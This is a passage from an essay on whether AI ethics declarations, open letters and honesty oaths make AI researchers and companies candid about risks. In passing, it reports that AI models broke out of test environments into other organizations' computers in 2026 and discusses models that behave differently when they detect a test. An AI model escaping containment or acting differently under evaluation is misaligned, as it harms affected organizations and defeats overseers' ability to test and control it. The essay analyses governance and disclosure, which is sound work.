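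This clause is broad. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of their test environments and got into other organizations' computers. Each incident was a security breach and presumably an unexpected effect, so under the clause the developer would have to tell a public authority as well as the owner of the computers. The clause would also cover a model that tried to break out and failed, because an undesirable effect does not have to hurt anyone. England's duty of candor in health care is narrower because it excludes near misses. The Montreal clause also has no exception for trade secrets.

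Its biggest gap is that it does not specify who must make the report. If an engineer discovers that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the duty might fall on the engineer, the engineer's manager or the company. The engineer could tell the manager and reasonably assume the manager would inform the authorities, and the manager could assume the legal department would do it. "Stakeholders" is also vague, like "appropriate parties" in the ACM code.

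A second clause, under prudence, assigns responsibility to public institutions and businesses. Those in sectors that pose a significant danger to people or to the organization of society should share errors and flaws "publicly" and "on a global scale". Frontier AI would surely count as such a sector today. This is the only clause in either declaration that calls for telling the general public about a system's faults. But it uses "should" where the reporting clause uses "must", and it applies to organizations. A researcher whose employer hid a flaw could cite the clause against the employer, but would not have personally violated it.

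The prudence principle also calls for strict reliability and security tests before a system goes on the market, and the tests "must be open to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders". Regulators could then learn about a dangerous system before it hurt customers, but they might not learn about one that a company used only internally.

One clause under responsibility could discourage developers from reporting errors. If a system does harm, but is "proven to be reliable" and was used as intended, it is "not reasonable" to blame the people who developed it. This protection depends on proof that the system was reliable, and every error a developer reports makes that harder to prove. A developer who knew of many unexplained failures would have a reason to keep them private, although the clause might also make developers more willing to report harm because they would have less to fear.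 The drafters could have avoided this problem by protecting only developers who had reported the errors they knew about.

### Events and beliefs

| | Asilomar AI Principles | Montreal Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody in particular; the principles are norms for the field | Anyone involved in AI, in general terms; only the clause on public sharing names institutions and businesses |
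| What must they say? | Nothing specific | Errors, unexpected or undesirable effects, security breaches and data leaks |
| To whom? | Other researchers and policymakers, in general terms | Public authorities, stakeholders and those affected; in dangerous sectors, the public |
| When? | Not stated | After discovery, with no deadline |
| What follows if they don't? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

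The Montreal Declaration's reporting clause comes closer to a duty of candor than anything in the Asilomar principles. It specifies what must be reported, to whom and roughly in what circumstances, and it requires people to report without being asked. If it also specified who must report and set a deadline, a legislature could use most of it as the first draft of a law on AI incidents.

But the clause applies to discoveries about a system that already exists. A researcher who thinks that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, or that the company has no workable plan for controlling its next model, has not discovered an operating error and could comply fully while keeping that belief private.

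A duty to report events can also bring out some beliefs, provided that somebody reads the reports and asks questions. Suppose a team finds that its method for keeping models honest works less well on each larger model it tests. This is an undesirable effect, so the team must report it. Any competent regulator reading the report would ask what would happen with a model ten times as large, and the answer would probably reveal the team's private forecast.

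The general statement of the prudence principle comes closer to covering beliefs directly. It requires "every person involved in AI development" to anticipate adverse consequences "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures to avoid them. Individual researchers must therefore form a view about what might go wrong, which is more than any Asilomar principle requires of them. The principle does not mention telling anyone, but warning the public is arguably sometimes the only appropriate measure left, especially for a junior researcher who cannot stop a project. That argument seems sound for a researcher who has raised a serious danger internally and got nowhere. It is much weaker for one with a general worry about the whole field, because colleagues could sensibly disagree about whether another public warning would prevent anything.

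The declaration's introduction also lists its intended readers, including those who want "to be able to alert public opinion when necessary". This at least treats public warnings by researchers as legitimate. But a list of readers creates no duty, so it supports people who want to speak but does not oblige anyone to.

The drafters were probably not thinking about researchers' probability estimates. The preamble warns against the illusion "that we can master the future through calculations", a reference to running society by algorithm. The workshops concentrated on matters such as hospitals, policing and jobs, which was a reasonable choice in 2018. People who discuss a misdiagnosis by a hospital's AI system will naturally ask who should tell the patient, and this focus may explain why the rules on errors are better than those from Asilomar, where participants gave more attention to superintelligence.

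### What became of the two texts

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. The State Senate approved Assemblyman Kevin Kiley's resolution without opposition on August 30. The Future of Life Institute called this a historic show of support, but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018), reprints all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The only action it requires is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to Kiley.

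Five years later another member of the Assembly, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution. In its analysis, the committee observed that six years amounted to "several lifetimes" in technology, but found the principles as relevant as ever. It also said that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of extinction, about which leading AI executives had just signed a statement. That was a little careless, since the analysis reprints principle 21, on existential risks. Nobody registered support or opposition. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 to 0 and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, the last step on record.

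A unanimous vote can suggest that a text of this kind has little practical force. If legislators had thought the principles would force Californian companies to disclose or stop anything, somebody would probably have objected.

The Montreal organizers intended their declaration to lead to rules. Dilhac told a Canadian parliamentary committee that ethical principles should come first, followed by standards, regulations and legislation (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). He and Abrassart also hoped that professional bodies would amend their codes of conduct. Work of this kind has begun in health care. The Université de Montréal website presents a model code of ethics on AI for health professionals by Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis, who had helped write the declaration. A professional order that adopted such a code could discipline members who ignored it. Some of the declaration's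 ideas would then become enforceable for doctors and nurses before they were for AI developers.

The Montreal Declaration has mostly inspired voluntary work. Organizations that signed it often use its principles to create their own tools, according to Innovating Canada, and several research centers have built projects on it. The university has run a summer school on AI and human rights for about 40 people at a time and awarded small grants, including $13,276 for a project on access to AI for people with disabilities.

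Bretel's interviews are rare evidence of what signers did after signing. One company said that its engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist, who supervised each project from design to market. Another believed it had a small share of responsibility for products that contained its software, such as medical robots. A third wanted models that outsiders could audit. None of the answers Bretel reports describes an organization telling a public authority about a flaw in its own AI system. The interviews therefore give no sign that the reporting clause had changed anyone's practice, but they are weak evidence that signers ignored it, because Bretel interviewed few organizations and asked mainly about responsibility.

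Neither group of organizers has revised its text, which is unsurprising for Asilomar because the institute never promised a new edition. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, June 2026) is a separate text by other people, with principles from another conference at the same site.

The lack of a revision is more awkward for Montreal, because Dilhac and Abrassart wrote in 2018 that it would be unreasonable to present the declaration as final when major innovations in AI were arriving every two to five years. The Université de Montréal reviewed the declaration's first four years in a 2022 activity report, and some of its authors met in February 2023 to discuss how to apply it. Bretel concluded later that year that the declaration's concepts did not need updating, even for generative AI, though its recommendations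 might. The university's *News about the declaration* contains no announcement of a new version, and its latest item concerns a summer school in May 2024. A revision could have named who must report errors and added forecasts of serious harm to the list of things to report.

### Whether a signer can break the principle on self-improvement

Principle 22 is the best Asilomar principle to test against later conduct, because it covers a specific kind of system and uses the word "must". It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system then does the same. A critic might try to show that a signer who now helps run an AI company had broken it.

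The critic would first have to show that the company's system was "designed to recursively self-improve". A company could train a general model to write software, and its researchers could then use that model to write the code and run the experiments for the next one. The improvement might be very fast, but the signer could say that nobody designed the model to improve itself, since it only helped people who were improving something else. The wording allows this excuse, but it is a poor one, because the principle is clearly aimed at rapid growth in what AI can do, and that growth is just as dangerous if an employee presses a button between one model and the next.

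The critic would also have to show that the control measures were not "strict", and the principle sets no minimum to judge them by, such as cutting the system off from the internet or having outsiders test the controls. The break-outs of 2026 look like good evidence against OpenAI, which was one of the two companies involved and had research leaders who had endorsed the principles. But strict measures can still fail, and OpenAI could say that its measures were strict by the standards of the industry and that it tightened them after the incident.

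Even a proven failure would be hard to attribute to a signer. The principle requires that the systems "be subject to" controls but does not specify who must impose them. People signed as individuals, and most employees of a large company can truthfully say that someone else was in charge of security. This defense is weakest for the people at the top. A chief executive who had signed and then decided to run a self-improving system without proper controls could not reasonably argue that the principle was addressed to someone else.

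A signer who deliberately released a program that copied and rewrote itself across the internet, with no means of stopping it, would violate principle 22 on any reading. The principle therefore has some content, but it clearly prohibits only conduct that hardly any AI company would openly defend.

Principle 22 also does not require anyone to reveal that they are building a self-improving system or to describe its controls, so a critic would usually have to rely on leaks or on what the company chose to announce.

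A critic can usually show only that a signer has been inconsistent. A journalist could ask a signer which control measures their company uses and why they count as strict. A signer who replied that no special measures were necessary would be contradicting a text that still carries their name, and would owe the public an explanation. A declaration of principles is modestly useful in this way, especially when its signers give interviews.

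The Asilomar principle on self-improvement could have been specific enough to show when a signer had broken it. Principle 18 is also vague. It says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but nobody can tell which signers have failed to do so. By contrast, an engineer who signs the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge and then joins a program to build such weapons has plainly broken a promise. A similar pledge on self-improvement could have read: "I will not work on any AI system that can change its own training without a person approving each change."

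Thousands of people will sign a promise even if they could be caught breaking it. By 2022 the weapons pledge had about two-thirds as many individual signers as the Asilomar principles have now. But most AI researchers never intended to build weapons, so the pledge required little of them. A similar promise about self-improving AI would restrict the work many Asilomar signers were hired to do.

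## Signed statements on extinction risk

Since 2023, the leaders of several frontier AI companies have signed public statements about the dangers of their own technology. Signing commits them to even less than endorsing the Asilomar principles, which at least describe how AI developers should behave. But the statements are more directly relevant to candor, because the signers are telling the public something about what they believe.

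### What a signature does

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By signing, he reported a belief, and the public learned that he took the risk seriously, or at least wanted people to think he did.

He also lent his reputation to the text. Most readers cannot judge an argument about superintelligence for themselves, and a familiar name gives them a reason to pay attention. The organizers of a July 2026 letter clearly understood this. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that an OpenAI employee known online as roon signed it under a real name, but the organizers thought printing the nickname would be "cooler".

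A list of signers also lets people see who agrees with them. An engineer who worries about AI but has never heard a colleague mention it may assume that no one else is worried. If the engineer then finds two hundred colleagues on a list, the subject becomes easier to bring up at work.

An anonymous signature shows colleagues that they are not alone, but reporters cannot bring it up if the signer later plays down the danger. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the July letter's signatures from the day it came out. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 gave an employer but no name. Some may have wanted privacy. Others may have feared trouble at work, which would be notable because the letter is mild and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly support it.

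### The main texts from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

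The Center for AI Safety released its much shorter text on May 30. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed in the first week, according to the center. They included the heads of three leading companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leader from Meta had signed.

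On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. The first signers ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Stephen Fry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed, nor had Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The leaders of some smaller AI companies did sign, including Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang.

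The statement had almost 65,000 signatures within the month and now has 134,015, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is a much larger petition than the others and can show that a ban is popular, but members of the public have no inside knowledge to disclose. The total may also be a little unreliable. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on the day of the launch, plex (2025) suspected that it included names from the campaign group Eko, whose checks looked looser.

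In March 2026 a coalition issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website lists about 40 endorsing organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, but no frontier AI company. One clause is titled "Capability Honesty". Honesty about what a system can do would help the public, but a company could describe its newest model's abilities accurately while its researchers kept quiet about what they feared later models would lead to.

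Employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that appeared on July 28, 2026. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signers, according to Willison (2026).

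Many of those signers are senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz does not name Altman among the prominent OpenAI signers, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

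Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The other 96 percent of the combined workforce did not necessarily disagree, since many sell software or run payroll, and some may not have heard of the letter within a day.

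Company leaders have been selective about what they sign. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 sentence, which required nothing specific of them. Neither signed the call for a ban, which would have stopped much of what their companies are trying to do. Amodei signed again in 2026, when the text included no request for any company to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the July letter is about as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. He is probably right, and if so, a long list of executives suggests that the text is undemanding.

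### Assertions, demands and missing promises

| Text | What the signers assert | What they demand, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Powerful AI poses profound risks to society | A six-month pause, from AI laboratories or, failing that, governments |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | Nothing from anyone in particular |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nothing directly | A ban, presumably from governments |
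| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Companies are racing to replace people | AI that serves humanity, mainly from those who build it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI progress may soon outrun human control, and the world lacks tools to slow it | Support for building those tools, from the US government |

Six of the July letter's seven sentences are assertions, including the claim that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The seventh is the request to the government. The signers do not commit to doing anything themselves, and the same is true of the pause letter, the extinction sentence and the call for a ban.

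Musk's case shows that a demand on others does little to bind the person who makes it. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. He had not promised to stay out of the business, and he could say that a pause only made sense if everyone joined it. Critics could still call him inconsistent for building the kind of laboratory he wanted to stop.

The employees who signed in July 2026 had a similar excuse, but a better one because they stated it in the letter. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. That explains why nobody promised to slow down unilaterally, but not why nobody made a conditional promise. Amodei, for instance, could have promised that Anthropic would slow its automated research if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta verifiably did the same. Anthropic would not have had to slow down until its rivals did.

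One possible reason is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Two signers, Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, mentioned it as an obstacle to coordination. This is a fair worry for chief executives, but much less so for individual researchers, who could have promised to tell the public if automated research started to get out of hand.

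The extinction sentence is harder to classify than the others because "should be a global priority" sounds like a demand, but it doesn't specify who should meet it. A signer who runs an AI company could read it as a request to governments, while a government minister who signed could read it as a request to AI companies.

### The case that signing produced candor

The organizers of the 2023 statement wanted to make people more candid. They wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

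The sentence did provide a useful record that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all regarded extinction from AI as a serious enough risk to rank with nuclear war. They signed it despite an obvious commercial reason to reassure their customers. If a lobbyist for one of these companies dismisses the subject as science fiction, a legislator can ask why the company's chief executive signed.

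Later signatures also show that opinion inside the companies changed. No Meta leader had signed in May 2023. Dawn Song signed that year as a professor at Berkeley. By July 2026 she was a vice president at Meta, and she signed again alongside the company's chief scientist.

Supporters also value these texts for showing people who already agree that others do too. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts took severe risks seriously. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing a letter in 2026. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" (quoted in ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

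A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, knows that the others know this, and so on. If every researcher at two companies privately wants to slow down, but each thinks the rival company is full of enthusiasts, nobody will propose it. A public list of names can quickly correct that mistake. Staff at Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning in an earlier letter about military AI, writing that the government's pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

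Whether this knowledge changes what companies do depends on what each would gain by racing. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 2. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 3.

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, a company can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is therefore better whenever *p* is above two-thirds. If a company had put *p* at one-half, and seeing the rival's chief scientist on a list of signatories raised its estimate to three-quarters, the list alone would change its decision. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player would slow down if it were sufficiently sure that the other would too.

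If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the whole economy, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and according to Axios, the AI companies are in one. If so, each would race even if it were certain that its rival was frightened and about to stop. Common knowledge of everyone's fear would achieve nothing without an enforceable agreement.

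The July letter makes sense in either game, since it publishes the signers' names and asks for the means of enforcement. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped that publishing the names would help. He commented that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can all see that the others want to slow down too. But he read a lot into the signatures, since Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while stating that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

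In akrolsmir's copy, 70 signers, about 6 percent, added comments, and several went well beyond the text. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety testing platform at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the means of controlling it were not on track to be ready.

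These people each volunteered, under their own names, a belief about a technology their employers were building, which is the hardest step in being candid. The organizers got those beliefs by putting a comment box next to the signature. They could have collected many more, in a comparable form, by adding a second box for the signer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### The case that signing replaced candor

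The 2023 sentence contains no probability, evidence or plan. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in two could sign it, but so could someone who puts it at one in a thousand, since that still means 8 million expected deaths, enough to call the risk a global priority. The public therefore learns almost nothing from their signatures about whether to be mildly concerned or terrified.

The July letter is longer but no more specific. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". The letter mentions neither extinction nor the break-out that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Tim Fist, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, pointed out that it gives lawmakers no conclusive evidence and does not specify what any intervention would look like. Mowshowitz agreed that both were missing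 but thought including them would have been a serious mistake.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, went through the letter clause by clause. He liked the plain admission that automated research might escape human control, but objected to the opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, nobody would accept a joint statement that began by praising the better commutes the bridge might bring.

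Soares criticized the phrase "emerging risks" even more strongly. He suspected that readers were supposed to think of models that hack other companies, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended the choice because it let people with very different views of the danger support the same practical request.

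That is a good political defense of the letter, but it is less convincing as a defense of the letter's candor. A signer who means "AI might kill everyone" but chooses words that readers will take to mean "AI might cause more security breaches" comes close to misleading them. Soares proposed a replacement sentence in which society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought that "stop" would have put off too many signers.

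Only the organizers faced a trade-off between clarity and signatures. A researcher could sign a cautious letter and still say frankly, in the comment box or in a newspaper, what he or she took "emerging risks" to mean, but about 94 percent of the first day's signers left the box empty.

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the July letter. In September they told the public far more about their views, including Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent. Anyone who relied on the letter alone would have badly underestimated how concerned either man was.

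But the same two cases count against the claim that signing *replaces* candor. If a signature satisfied people's wish to speak, Coxon and Hubinger should have been less likely to speak again, yet both did about six weeks later. The letter may well have made it easier for them by showing how many colleagues were also worried. Soares himself called the letter progress, though he found it "a far cry from real candor".

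Companies are more likely than individual researchers to treat a signature as a substitute for a professional code. OpenAI endorsed the July letter, and Altman publicly took some credit for its wording. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide" between those who want AI to spread quickly and those who want to slow it down. Such an executive gets credit for being responsible without having to change any product plans. When a company helps write its employees' letter, the public can't be sure the employees would have written the same thing on their own.

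Publicity and sincerity can go together. Altman also disclosed that the break-out had led OpenAI to pause some of its training, which is better evidence of concern than a signature. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. Elsewhere he said the letter almost seemed like "a call for help".

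### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a new group of signers issued a three-sentence declaration, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape control and concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power".

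"We must reject" comes closer to a promise than anything in the other statements, because "we" includes the signer. A signer who bought Anthropic shares soon afterwards would appear to contradict the statement. But "reject" could mean refusing to invest, refusing to use the company's products, or merely disapproving, so most signers could keep their word without changing much of what they do.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, as well as three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, a former prime minister of Nepal and the novelist Joanne Harris. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.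 Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

This breadth makes the statement politically striking, but a signature is little evidence of what the signer thinks about extinction risk. Elmore and Verdon, for example, presumably want Anthropic to do opposite things. Even someone who considers self-improving AI harmless could sign, because the first sentence only reports what Anthropic says about it.

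The Center for AI Safety could have been clearer about the statement's origins. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, its newsletter reported that the center had led the statement. Both can be true, but few readers of the announcement would have guessed that the center had led it. The lapse is small, but it is awkward because the campaign was about someone else's misleading image.

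Anthropic's leaders have more or less conceded the first charge. The July letter that Amodei signed acknowledges that every company is under pressure not to slow down. The charge about pledges refers to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The charge about lobbying probably refers to a draft law that Anthropic circulated privately to members of Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that bill stronger than its main rival in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. That criticism is serious, but it doesn't show that the company acted out of self-interest.

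Anthropic had answered similar accusations earlier in the autumn, after Coxon resigned in September. A spokesperson claimed that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had always been open about both the risks and the benefits. Its prospectus gives this some support, since about 100 of the 335 pages concern risks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), although any company selling shares has to list them.

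In October, the campaigner Nathan Calvin asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would raise the standard for everyone else by building frontier AI responsibly. If that is right, it is not hypocritical to warn about a technology while building it, because both are part of the same plan. But the plan depends on rivals copying Anthropic's precautions. If its models mainly push OpenAI and Google to release their own sooner, Anthropic is worsening the race it warns about.

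Much of the disagreement is over what "safe" means. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic's defenders tend to compare it with other AI companies, while the signers compare it with what they think the danger requires. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues instead that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbots do now, and that it used a "veneer of safety" as marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

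The MisAnthropic Statement could also make companies less candid. Its introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". An executive at a rival could conclude that it is safer never to warn anyone, since a company that issues no warnings can't be criticized for failing to live up to them. The signers would reasonably answer that they object to what Anthropic does after it warns people. But they could have avoided rewarding silence by also demanding that every frontier AI company publish what its leaders believe about the risk.

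## Evidence on whether oaths, codes and pledges change behavior

In many experiments by economists and psychologists, people usually lie slightly less after they swear to be honest, though the effect depends a good deal on the oath's wording. AI companies' pledges have a more discouraging record. Google and Anthropic have each dropped a prominent commitment, and both gave competition as a reason.

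### Honesty oaths in the laboratory

Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University led the largest experiment, the MegaOath study, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024. According to Aarhus BSS's *A promise is not just a promise*, 21,506 people in the United States and Britain played an online game for real prizes. They earned income by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they reported, so they could gain by lying. The tax went to the Red Cross. The researchers compared players who took no oath with players who took one of 21 honesty oaths.

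The oaths raised tax compliance, the share of their income that players reported, by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain was 3.9 points, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). Players were fairly honest, with overall compliance of 86 percent, which limited how much the oaths could raise it. In the most effective oath, players declared that they would "provide honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It cut the share of tax that went unpaid from 21.9 percent to 11.6 percent.

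That oath specified the exact behavior the researchers wanted. The second most effective one stated that misreporting was forbidden, while appeals to morality had surprisingly little effect. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, a co-author, advises employers to avoid general pledges and spell out what they want people to do. Most AI oaths are general. The Oxford Oath's promise to have "worthy motivations" resembles the oaths that failed, whereas a promise to publish a risk estimate every January is closer to the one that worked best. Moral appeals may work better in public, though. IESE suggests that they had little effect because the players were acting in private, and practitioners would take the Oxford Oath before witnesses.

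Hafenbrädl also thinks oaths could be especially useful when employees report information that is hard to verify. A researcher's private estimate of extinction risk is very hard to verify.

An oath also works better when people recognize that they are lying. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, paired up participants in a laboratory in Montpellier. A computer rolled a die and showed the result to one of each pair, the sender, who then reported a number to the other, the receiver. The receiver chose a number, and the payoffs depended on whether it matched the die. In one round, if the receiver believed a lie, the sender gained 1 point and the receiver lost 5. In another round, a believed lie gained both players 10 points. Participants earned about 11 euros on average, including 5 for turning up.

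Before the game, the researchers invited half of the 240 senders to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth, and 115 of those 120 signed. Half of each group then read neutral instructions about choosing a message, and the other half read instructions that called a false message a lie. With the neutral instructions, senders lied in 34.2 percent of decisions without the oath and 30.4 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the instructions that mentioned lying, the oath reduced lying from 25.4 percent to 17.1 percent. The oath had a larger effect when the experiment was repeated with 224 new senders who each made a single decision. With the oath, lying fell from 33.3 to 12.7 percent under the instructions that mentioned lying, and from 43.9 to 27.3 percent under the neutral ones.

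In the first experiment, senders who lied under oath after neutral instructions took longer to decide (a median of 37 seconds instead of 31). Jacquemet and colleagues infer that these people knew they were lying but took the neutral wording as permission. A researcher who tells a reporter that the company "takes safety seriously" may be in a similar position. The press office calls this messaging and colleagues say much the same, so the researcher may never think a general oath to tell the truth applies. A promise not to give "false comfort" about the risk would probably work better, because it describes what the researcher is doing.

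Oaths seem to work mainly on people who are already ambivalent. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020) found that an oath in tax games reduced the number of people who lied some of the time but not the number who always lied. In the sender-receiver experiment in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 percent under oath. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the share of people who were honest in both rounds more than tripled. An oath might stop an executive who dislikes misleading the public, but probably not one who has decided to do it.

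An oath can also change what listeners believe. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) reported in *Coordination with Communication under Oath* that when both sides in a coordination game signed an oath, senders' messages became more truthful and receivers trusted them more. The extra trust is good if the people who swear deserve it. If an oath led the public to trust an AI company's staff more without making the staff any franker, the public would be worse off.

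Loyalty to another person can largely cancel an oath's effect. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, ran seven online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. An oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by 21 percent, so if half of a group would have cheated without the oath, about 44 percent would cheat with it. When participants were also committed to another person, such as a partner who shared the winnings, the oath reduced the odds by only 5 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. AI researchers usually like their colleagues, and many own shares in their employer, so the second figure is probably the better guide to their behavior.

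Even these modest results may overstate the effect of oaths. An earlier analysis of many experiments found a small positive effect, but Zickfeld and colleagues report that it also found signs of publication bias, in which studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Tests outside the laboratory have found mixed effects or none.

The Montpellier team could measure the oath's effect because almost everyone they asked signed it. If only the most candid researchers took an AI oath, they would remain more candid than their colleagues, and the oath would look effective even if it had not changed their behavior.

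### Moral reminders and the ACM code

Reading a list of principles involves no promise, and the evidence that it changes behavior is weaker than the evidence for oaths. Much of the early optimism about such lists came from a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, and then to solve puzzles by finding pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Two people chosen at random would win $10 for each puzzle they said they had solved. Some participants kept their answer sheets, so they could exaggerate their scores undetected. In that group, people who had recalled books claimed 4.22 puzzles on average, compared with 2.77 for people who had recalled the Commandments.

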